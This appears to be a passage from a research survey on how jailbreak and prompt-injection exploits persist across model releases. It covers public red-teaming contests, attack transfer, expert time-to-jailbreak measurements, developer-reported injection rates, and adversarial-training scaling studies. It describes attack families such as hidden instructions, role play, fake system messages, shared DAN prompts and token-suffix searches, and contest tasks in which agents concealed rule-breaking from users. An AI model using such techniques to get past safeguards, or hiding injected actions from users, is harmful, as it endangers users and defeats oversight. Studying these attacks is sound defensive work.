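The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

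People attacked only the prompt injection defences that the team had tested on simulated agents. They succeeded in every scenario, including those where a static attack never worked, though most individual submissions failed. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, between 0.2% and 1.4% of submissions succeeded, with or without a defence. The defences didn't reliably lower the success rate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 28.8% without a defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting, perhaps because contestants reused attacks that had worked on the undefended version.

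The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the defence. With no added defence, the search program broke all the scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% of them on GPT-5 Mini.

### The defences trained on attacks

Three of the twelve defences bear directly on whether exploits survive retraining. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign each trained a model on attacks produced with programs and simple rules.

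The reinforcement learning program, not human attackers, produced the results for StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Against StruQ, the program only had to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. It succeeded in every case, usually with text that imitated instructions from the system's operator.

Li and colleagues call the Circuit Breakers defence RR. In their 2024 tests, six attack programs together broke it on 8.3% of requests, while people broke it on 51.7%. A year later, a program broke it on every request in a test built from the same collection. The two studies used different set-ups and judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large change. The attacks had improved, and the later program's input also included the published description of how the defence works.

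Meta SecAlign is a further-trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. Nasr and colleagues attacked both models, so their results show how much harder the training made attacks to find. The search program broke 100% of the scenarios on the original model and 96% on SecAlign. In the scenarios it broke, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. That increase, a factor of about 2.6, is similar to the doubling at Redwood, but it makes little difference when a program can make hundreds of queries.

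Nasr and colleagues point out that, for image classifiers, only training that kept generating new attacks against the current model gave meaningful protection. KataGo's nine rounds of training came closer to this than any of the three defences did, but new cyclic attacks still beat the final network.

### Public red-teaming contests

Public contests have tested commercial models on a much larger scale. Gray Swan ran one in March and April 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Contestants tried to make an agent break its rules, either by talking to it directly or by hiding instructions in material it read. In one scenario, they had to get a medical clerk's assistant to reveal another patient's records.

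Dziemian and colleagues describe its successor, a contest held in late 2025 that covered only hidden instructions. In most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to conceal from the user that anything had gone wrong, which made success harder.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
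| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the spring contest, people eventually made every model fail in all 44 scenarios. In the later contest, they made Claude Opus 4.5 fail in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Some of the difference is probably progress, but Opus 4.5 also faced fewer attempts (12,000, compared with an average of about 80,000 per model in the spring contest), and the tasks were different.

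Success rates in the later contest ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against most models accumulated at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks.

### Which attacks transfer to other models

After each contest, the organisers reran successful attacks on other models. This directly tests whether the exact exploit still works on a different or newer model.

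Attacks from the first contest often worked on other models. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly all of them. Models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. A single template, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

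The second contest showed more clearly that attacks transfer better from resistant models to weaker ones than in the other direction. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. The attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models but never on Opus 4.5.

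A developer who retests a much stronger model with attacks collected from weak ones will get a reassuring result almost regardless of the model's real weaknesses. An attack found on the strongest model threatens users of nearly every other model, including those still on older versions.

The researchers also tried all 2,679 attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which came out too late for the contest. The attacks succeeded in 16% of cases, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's improvement, because the collection includes attacks that people developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while nobody in the contest had worked on Gemini 3 Pro.

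### Capability and robustness

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack in either contest. Zou and colleagues cite GPT-4.5, which was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but was not correspondingly more robust.

In the later contest, models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions tended to fail less often. The correlation between score and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

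The pattern was more regular among models from a single developer. Attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded 1.3% of the time for Haiku 4.5, the smallest, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. That would be good news for developers, who control the training. But the evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, most with extended reasoning turned off.

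Gray Swan has kept the contest going. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further editions in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public contest in which people attack agents inside software that companies sell. Its results would be easier to apply to real products than those from simulated scenarios, because the software includes filters and limits on what the agent may do.

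### Budgets, shared tricks and harmless successes

Many of these attacks took little computing or time, although Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing, which critics could call unrealistic. Across the defences they tested on agents, the search program's median number of queries before a first success ranged from 13 to 110, and it rarely gained much after 100 or 200 queries. The people in Li and colleagues' study usually needed about a quarter of an hour.

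The objection has more force for the strongest models. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, or about once in 200 attempts, and contestants never succeeded in 24 of its 37 scenarios. Unlike a real attacker, they could also read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn. A persistent attacker who could respond to the agent's behaviour might do better.

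Contestants also learn from one another and from public examples, and they can reuse a trick that works on one model against the next. This inflates measures of transfer and means that the 8,648 successes represent far fewer weaknesses. Real attackers share tricks too, so the sharing doesn't make the contests unrealistic. It is also useful to developers, because closing one widely copied exploit family could stop a large part of the attacks.

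Average success rates have the opposite problem. Anyone can enter a public contest, so the average includes many beginners and people who resubmit the same text repeatedly. It is a poor measure of the threat from the few skilled attackers a company should worry about most.

Successful attacks vary a lot in how much harm they would cause. In a jailbreak, the attacker gets text, which may be wrong or freely available elsewhere. Redwood's contractors mostly found borderline cases, and Anthropic's reviewers often couldn't agree on what counted as harmful. Ganguli and colleagues say their crowdworkers might not have been able to judge whether instructions for making a weapon were any good.

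Li and colleagues had human red-teamers attack a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology, using 43 questions on the subject. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to get answers within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and let them choose their questions. Across 240 hours of work, their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of six attack programs combined, but lower than against any of the four defences in the main test. A lack of expertise may therefore be a real barrier for the most dangerous requests.

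In a prompt injection, the harm is an action, such as sending a file or approving a payment, so a program can check whether the agent took it. This makes the results of the agent contests harder to dismiss, although the actions were simulated and some were minor. One task was to make an assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline.

### Whether programs have overtaken people

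Nasr and colleagues compared people with their search program on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them could attempt a scenario and the program had only one run at each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. So in 2025 the program was already competitive with a good individual attacker, but not with a large group.

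The search program tried encodings, other languages, fake system messages and many other disguises, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. If this is typical, programs are mainly an easy way to find variants within known exploit families, while new families are more likely to come from people, as role play did at Anthropic. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one search program on one set of tasks.

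Automated attackers have become much stronger since then. On coding tasks without extra detectors, the later version of Gray Swan's attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in about nine out of ten attempts, far more often than people did against the older Opus 4.5 in the late 2025 contest. These figures don't show which is better, because the program had practised on the same scenarios and the human attempts included those of beginners. But they are a good reason not to assume that people still lead as they did in 2025. In a fair comparison, skilled people and current programs would get the same new scenarios, the same knowledge of the defence and a similar budget, and would be scored on both the scenarios they broke and the exploit families they found.

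## How successive language models have held up

The 2025 contests compared models available at about the same time. Researchers have tracked exploits across releases by rerunning old prompts on newer models and timing experts as they looked for new prompts. Most shared prompts eventually stop working. Finding a replacement now takes far longer for some models and topics, but hardly any longer for others.

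### How long shared prompts last

ChatGPT users shared jailbreak prompts on platforms such as Discord and FlowGPT. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen and colleagues grouped such prompts by similarity and tested them on the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the larger groups worked about as well on the June version as on the March one. On the November version, 70.9% of them succeeded less than a tenth of the time, including the ones that had worked best before. So most of the popular prompts lasted at least three months and were nearly useless within eight, though three versions are too few to date the change more precisely.

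The November version even refused to work out 1 + 1 when the question came inside one of the failed prompts. OpenAI had apparently taught the model to recognise the text around the request. Claude v1.3 had reacted similarly to role play. A fix like this can stop every copy of a popular prompt without making the model better at recognising a harmful request in new wording.

Most prompts from the smaller groups failed too, but three, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time. OpenAI may have missed them because fewer people were using them. If so, an exploit lasts longer when its owner doesn't share it widely.

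Hand-written prompts also became less effective over the same three versions in *All in How You Ask for It* (2024). *JailbreakRadar* (2024) reran a range of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in February 2024, every attack on it became less effective except PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works on another. PAIR writes new prompts each time, so an update that blocks its old ones may not make it much less effective. Success rates kept changing slightly after the update, perhaps because OpenAI was still adjusting the model without announcing it. An exploit can therefore stop working even if the model's name stays the same.

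*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes a similar test with much the same result. The jailbreak it introduced was tested in May, reported to developers and later tried on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, where it worked much less well but did not fail completely. The older attacks tried alongside it either failed or never reached the model. For instance, OpenAI's filters blocked many-shot prompts with 256 examples, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have resisted them by itself.

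An old prompt can also fail on a new model by chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a 2026 paper named for its main finding, includes a test of 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Only 151 (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model. A prompt that was reliable on one model was more likely to work on another if both had the same base model, the version that exists before a developer trains it to behave as an assistant. So when a developer replaces the base model, many old prompts will probably stop working even if the new model is no more resistant overall.

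Newer models seem more resistant overall, and not only because their developers have trained them on public tests. *SoK* (2026) compares older and newer models on HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and on a new collection that the models had almost certainly never seen. The newer models' advantage was nearly as large on the new collection (36.0%) as on HarmBench (40.2%). Attacks still succeeded 32.1% of the time against two older models that the researchers trained directly on HarmBench, compared with 19.8% for the best newer models. But two fairly recent open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, failed as much as 63% of the time.

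### Ten minutes and seven hours

How quickly old prompts fail matters less if an attacker can easily find new ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems. In every system whose safeguards they tested, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a range of forbidden requests. With these jailbreaks, they could get answers nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards.

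The institute compared two leading models released six months apart during 2024 and 2025. It measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of a set of requests about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes for the first model and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found.

The expert broke the first model in ten minutes using an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the second, which took seven hours. Public exploits had presumably stopped working well enough, though an exploit still existed. The ten minutes exclude the time somebody else spent inventing the public attack, so the work of inventing a jailbreak may have grown by much less than a factor of 40. However, a criminal who can look up attacks online still faces the full increase. The seven hours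 only have to be spent once, because anyone who gets hold of the new jailbreak can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

Outsiders would probably need longer than the institute's testers. OpenAI says it gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the others separately. The institute doesn't name the two models in its comparison or list the access its testers had to them. It expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the second one. The institute also notes that a model that complies may still give wrong answers or answers a novice couldn't use.

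We should be careful about drawing a trend from one pair of models, partly because search times depend on luck. Suppose two models are equally hard to break and an expert has the same small chance of success in every minute. Then the probability that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first is

1/(1 + r).

Seven hours divided by ten minutes gives r = 42, so the probability is 1 in 43, or about 2%. That would be fairly good evidence of a real difference if the institute had picked the two models before timing them, but it had many to choose from. If it had timed 30 equally hard models once each, there would be 435 possible pairs, and about 20 would differ by a factor of at least 42 by luck alone. Real search times may well vary less than this, but the comparison is better as evidence that some models have become hard to break than as an estimate of how fast models in general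 are improving.

### Where the protection is

Other results from the institute make luck an unlikely explanation. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, reported several more of these times in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), and called them a rough metric.

| Comparison | Slower to break | Faster to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models six months apart, biological misuse | over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
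| One model, biological misuse and other harmful topics | about 5 hours | about 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different developers | about 5 hours | about 30 minutes |

The difference between topics within a single model is almost as large as the difference between the two models six months apart. The well-defended model in the second row withstood attacks on other topics for only about ten minutes, as long as the older model in the first row lasted on biology. Most of the progress seems to have come from protecting particular topics, so a person asking the same model about anything else would hardly have noticed it.

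Davies attributes the differences to how much companies invest, for example in extra training or in separate programs that flag harmful conversations. Topics with few legitimate uses are also easier to protect, because a developer can block them without annoying many customers. The institute found that protection could be uneven even within a single category of misuse, with models answering some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

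Open-weight models are the easiest to break. FAR.AI, which posted the talk, puts the difference between open-weight and closed models at 15 times. An attacker with a copy of an open-weight model can cheaply train away its refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The institute found that open-weight models took about as little time to break as the less well-protected closed models.

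Stronger safeguards may have spread from biology to hacking since the 2025 talk, which gave a time of about ten minutes for topics outside biology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The article doesn't say whether the team found a universal jailbreak, so the two times may measure different things. In another test, the team got past a model's refusals by having a program send it thousands of questions.

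The testers have also improved. According to Davies, whenever developers made progress over the two years, the team came up with more sophisticated attacks. Someone using only 2024 methods might have needed much longer than seven hours on the second model, or failed. The recorded times therefore probably understate how much the defences improved. They are still the more useful figures for judging present risk, since real attackers can learn the new methods too.

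### Capability and resistance

Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand what an attacker was doing and refuse. The institute checked this against the spring 2025 contest it ran with Gray Swan. Models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, correlated only weakly with how often attacks on them succeeded (R² = 0.097).

R² measures how much better we can predict one quantity if we know another. Suppose we first guess that every model has the average attack success rate, then make new guesses with the best straight line through the capability scores. R² is the share by which the line reduces the sum of the squared errors:

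R² = 1 − (squared errors from the line) / (squared errors from the average).

Here, knowing a model's capability reduces the average squared error in predicting how well it resists attacks by 9.7%. The square root of that average, the typical error, shrinks by only 5%, because √(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.95. A buyer can therefore infer very little about a model's resistance to attacks from its capability. The corresponding correlation is √0.097, or about 0.31, practically the same strength as in the contest later that year.

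R² measures how closely the models follow the fitted line, which can be steep even when they are widely scattered around it, so a low R² doesn't show that capability has no effect. Davies mentions a slight tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better, though nothing close to a factor of 40. Companies also differ widely in how much they invest in safeguards, which could hide a real benefit from capability. Separating the two effects requires controlled experiments that change only the model's size or training. The contest also tested agents on many kinds of rule-breaking, so its results may not apply to the few topics that companies protect most heavily.

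Making a model more capable can sometimes help attackers. The institute gives the example of an attacker and a model communicating in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring program can't read. If a company improves the model but not the monitor, the whole system may become easier to exploit.

### Prompt injection rates that developers report

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) contains the longest published series on prompt injection. It gives the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts against major models from April 2024 to July 2025. The share fell somewhat but was still about half at the end.

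Attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 about seven times as often with ten attempts as with one, so a developer who reports only the single-attempt rate will seem to have a much safer model than one who reports the ten-attempt rate. Developers also differ in whether they test the model alone or with the filters around it.

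The mix of attacks could bias the trend in either direction. Bengio and colleagues say the rates come from tests run shortly after each model's release. If so, later models probably faced more skilled attackers, and the true improvement was larger than it looks. But they cite Zou and colleagues' report on the spring 2025 contest, by way of an Anthropic document. If the attacks came from that contest, people developed them against the models available then, which would have given a model from July 2025 an unfair advantage.

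Comparisons are more reliable when one tester uses the same attacks on several models. The Decoder published results from a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used for four of its 2026 models.

| Model | Attack success after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and only approved customers can use Mythos 5. In the system card for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

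These rates and the earlier figure of about half appear to come from different tests, so comparing them does not show that developers have nearly solved the problem. A model can have a low rate on one test and a very high rate on another. Opus 5 has the best result in the table, yet Gray Swan's specially trained attacker usually beat it on coding tasks.

Whether resistance to attacks improves or declines between models can depend on the test. Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula concluded from its system card that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injections. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting this and other declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline. It also mentions similar declines reported in OpenAI's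 documentation for GPT-5.5.

The safeguards can also determine which model an attacker reaches, since Anthropic's filters pass some requests to an older one. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a reading of the Fable 5.1 system card, that every successful attack in the company's tests of that system ran on the older model. Users of the product are still exposed to those failures, but the failures are poor evidence about the new model.

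### Jailbreak tests of the 2026 models

Jailbreak results from 2026 don't show steady improvement either. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* gives results for two attack programs on three Anthropic models. One program searches adaptively by revising its prompts, and the other makes a single attempt to persuade the model. The last two rows of the table count only prompts that the model answered.

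| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One attempt at persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The newest of the three models did worst, and the models differed mostly in how they handled a single persuasive prompt. Adaptive search worked about equally well on all three, usually after only one or two revisions, so these releases made little difference to a persistent attacker. Anthropic found something similar in its own tests. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its website improved the model's answers in both cases.

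The three models also failed on mostly different requests, which fits the finding that even identically trained models fail on different prompts. A developer who tests a new model only on the requests its predecessor failed will therefore miss most of the new model's failures.

These results cover harmful requests in general. Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 in the areas it protects most heavily. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100, which suggests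 the cheapest jailbreak cost less than about $140.

The leaderboard is the clearest sign that the differences Davies described in 2025 persisted into 2026. An attacker who only needs some capable model can choose the one with the weakest safeguards, however strong another company's are. The $14,000 also covers only what FAR.AI tried, so an attacker with more money or skill might still succeed.

GPT-5.6 Sol's good result may owe a lot to the filters around it. On OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks for hacking requests, the model refused only 59% of the time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the time, which OpenAI credits to new training techniques. The rate of failed refusals thus fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI chose these attacks itself and may have trained Astra on similar ones, so the improvement against new attacks could be smaller. OpenAI's safety overview for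 Astra says that the company also relied on internal and external testers to look for new jailbreaks, and that the model held up better in long interactions too.

Outsiders and developers don't always agree on whether a model has failed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. By July 1, the company had added a filter against the technique that had prompted US export controls. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that the filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The filter came about three weeks after the model's launch, whereas the popular ChatGPT jailbreak prompts of 2023 had lasted for months.

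Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. Testing that claim would require new attacks on both versions, because a filter that blocks less could stop all the old jailbreaks and still let new ones through. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again a single model with different safeguards, so a result for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

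None of the comparisons above includes Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The most recent Google model in them is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose poor leaderboard result may no longer reflect Google's safeguards.

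## What larger models, more data and more thinking time contribute

Researchers have tested what scaling contributes to robustness in controlled experiments that change one ingredient at a time. "Scaling" can refer to any of four:

- the number of parameters in the model
- the amount of data it learns from
- the computing spent on adversarial training
- the computing spent on each answer, usually by letting the model reason for longer before it replies

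Reasoning time is the only one that a developer can change without training the model again.

### Larger models without adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive of these experiments on language models. They used Pythia, a family of ten open-weight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All ten were trained on the same text, so they differ mainly in size. The researchers repeated some of the tests on Qwen2.5, a stronger and more modern family, using models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

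Most of the models sorted text into two classes instead of holding conversations, which leaves no doubt about whether an attack worked. They had six tasks:

| Task | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations the assistant is more helpful |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations the assistant is more harmless |
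| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are identical |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer |

For a seventh task, the researchers tested whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests.

Each attack added a short string of tokens to the text. RandomToken tried ten random tokens at a time until a set fooled the model or it reached its limit. GCG used the model's internal workings to improve ten tokens over several rounds. BEAST built a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. The attack success rate was the share of texts the model classified correctly before the attack that it got wrong afterward.

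Larger models were often, but not always, harder to attack. On film reviews, the GCG attack's typical success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on WordLength, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were harder to attack on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam.

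Chance differences between models can hide the effect of size. The first version of the study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024), compared copies of a model saved at different points in the last tenth of its original training. The copies differed in robustness at least as much as models that differed tenfold in size. A developer who replaces a model with one twice as large could easily end up with a less robust one by chance.

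The pattern was clearer in the chat versions of Qwen2.5, where each larger model resisted harmful requests better than the one before it. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it.

### What size adds to adversarial training

Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers against attacks. In each round, they used GCG to attack the current model and added 200 new examples to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and some unaltered, and made the attacks stronger over the rounds. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds it fell below 5% at every model size, and accuracy on ordinary text usually held steady or improved.

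Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more computing on a larger model, so they needed more computing in total. In the 2024 experiments, eight rounds on a model with 17.6 million parameters gave better protection than four rounds on one with 44.7 million, and took slightly less computing.

Which of these matters more depends on whether the developer is short of computing power or of new attacks to train on. A program can generate as many GCG strings as the developer's computing budget allows. Skilled people write new jailbreaks slowly, so when a developer relies on human-written attacks, a larger model that learns more from each one is worth its higher training cost. Developers still have to train large models against attacks, because a small model trained this way was more robust than a large one trained only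 on ordinary text.

In the classifiers, this protection extended only partly to attacks not used in training. Training on GCG protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. When the researchers moved the GCG string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection, while some small ones hardly improved with further training. When they moved it to the beginning, which a human reader would regard as the same trick, no model was reliably protected. They ran this last test only once per model because it takes so much computing.

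The two versions of the study report opposite results for one kind of transfer. In the 2024 version, training on random tokens protected models with more than 100 million parameters against GCG much better than smaller ones. In the 2025 version, the smaller models gained more. Neither result is a reliable basis for predicting how a far larger model will generalise.

### The price of attack and the price of defence

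Attackers can spend more too. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of a successful attack rise smoothly with the attacker's computing K:

success rate / (1 − success rate) = c × K^a.

The constants c and a depend on the model, the task and the attack. When success is rare, doubling K multiplies the success rate by about 2^a. Adversarial training lowered the success rate, but it still rose steadily as the attack used more compute.

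To compare the two sides, the researchers plotted the computing that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computing that the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

attacker's computing = C × (defender's computing)^s.

If s is 1 and both sides double their spending, the attacker's success rate stays the same. If s is below 1, it rises. When s is 0.5, for example, a defender who doubles spending forces the attacker to spend only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much to keep the success rate at 2%. If the attacker also doubles spending, the rate rises above 2%.

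The table works this out for some invented slopes.

| Slope | Attacker's cost if the defender doubles spending | Increase in defence spending needed to make attack ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 18 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1.2 | 2.30 times | 7 times |

Howe and colleagues report that the slope was below 1 for every model size, without giving the individual values. It was lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training. A few months earlier, Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive and a co-author of the study, had described a result more favourable to defenders. In his talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), he said that a developer could double the attacker's costs by doubling spending on adversarial training, which corresponds to a slope of 1.

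Defence also uses much more computing than an attack on a single text. In the plot in the February 2025 version of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, adversarial training took roughly 0.01% to 1% of the computing used for the model's original training, and the attack on a single text took about a ten-thousandth as much as the defence. This comparison makes defence look worse than it is, because the adversarial training is done once, while the attack must be run again for every text. At that ratio, the two sides have used the same amount of computing after 10,000 texts, and at a 2% success rate the attacker has succeeded about 200 times. That is a poor result for a spammer but could be an excellent one for somebody who needs a single dangerous answer.

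Howe and colleagues nevertheless think defence could win in the long run. The lines for larger models were higher on the plot, meaning that attackers needed more compute against them for the same relative amount of defence compute. If this continues as models grow, attacks will eventually require more compute than defence, even if the slope for each individual model stays below 1.

The argument is sound but limited, because it extrapolates from models with a few billion parameters, all attacked with one method. A better attack would lower every line, and a better defence would raise them. The researchers point out that their defence used GCG to generate training examples, which is inefficient. They also found that adversarial training helped large and small models in about the same proportion. The larger models' higher lines may therefore come mostly from the advantage they had on these tasks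 before adversarial training, and that advantage was unreliable. Gleave raised a different objection in his talk, that more capable models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets.

### Image classifiers trained at large scale

Researchers have tested larger amounts of adversarial training on image classifiers, which take much less computing to train. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as horses and trucks. The best networks get almost all of these pictures right without an attack, but the best network before this paper got only 71% right when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 levels.

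The researchers trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures, attacking the pictures throughout. They then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, leaving E as the lower limit. Making the training pictures more realistic reduces both B and E.

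The formula helped the researchers use computing power more efficiently. Their best network, trained on 300 million pictures, classified 74% of attacked pictures correctly. But they predict that accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as their best network used. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

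Part of the remaining gap comes from a flaw in the test. In a small experiment, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, because the attack had changed roughly one in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. A network that gives such a picture a different label hasn't really made a mistake. The realistic target is therefore about 90%, but more computing alone won't reach it in practice. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will require better training methods and network designs.

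More ordinary training data helps even less. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing image models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They altered test pictures in six ways, for example by laying geometric patterns over them or changing their artistic style. The average attack success rate followed

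success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log10(number of training pictures).

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in data lowers the success rate by about 3 percentage points. The rate falls from 36% with 1.2 million pictures to 23% with 22 billion, and reaching 10% would take about 10,000 times as much data as the largest collection. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters was associated with a larger fall of 13 points. Models with more parameters also tended to have more training data, so neither figure isolates the effect of data or parameters alone.

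Careful selection of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated collection and failed on 10.3% of the altered pictures. Two models trained on about 155 times as many pictures did almost as well.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three copies of an older network, ResNet50, on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns. The resulting protection carried over to patterns with a different structure but not to different colours. Six human volunteers averaged more than 93% correct even under heavy patterns. The alterations were mostly fixed in advance rather than tuned to each model, so an adaptive attacker would probably cause more errors.

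### Longer reasoning

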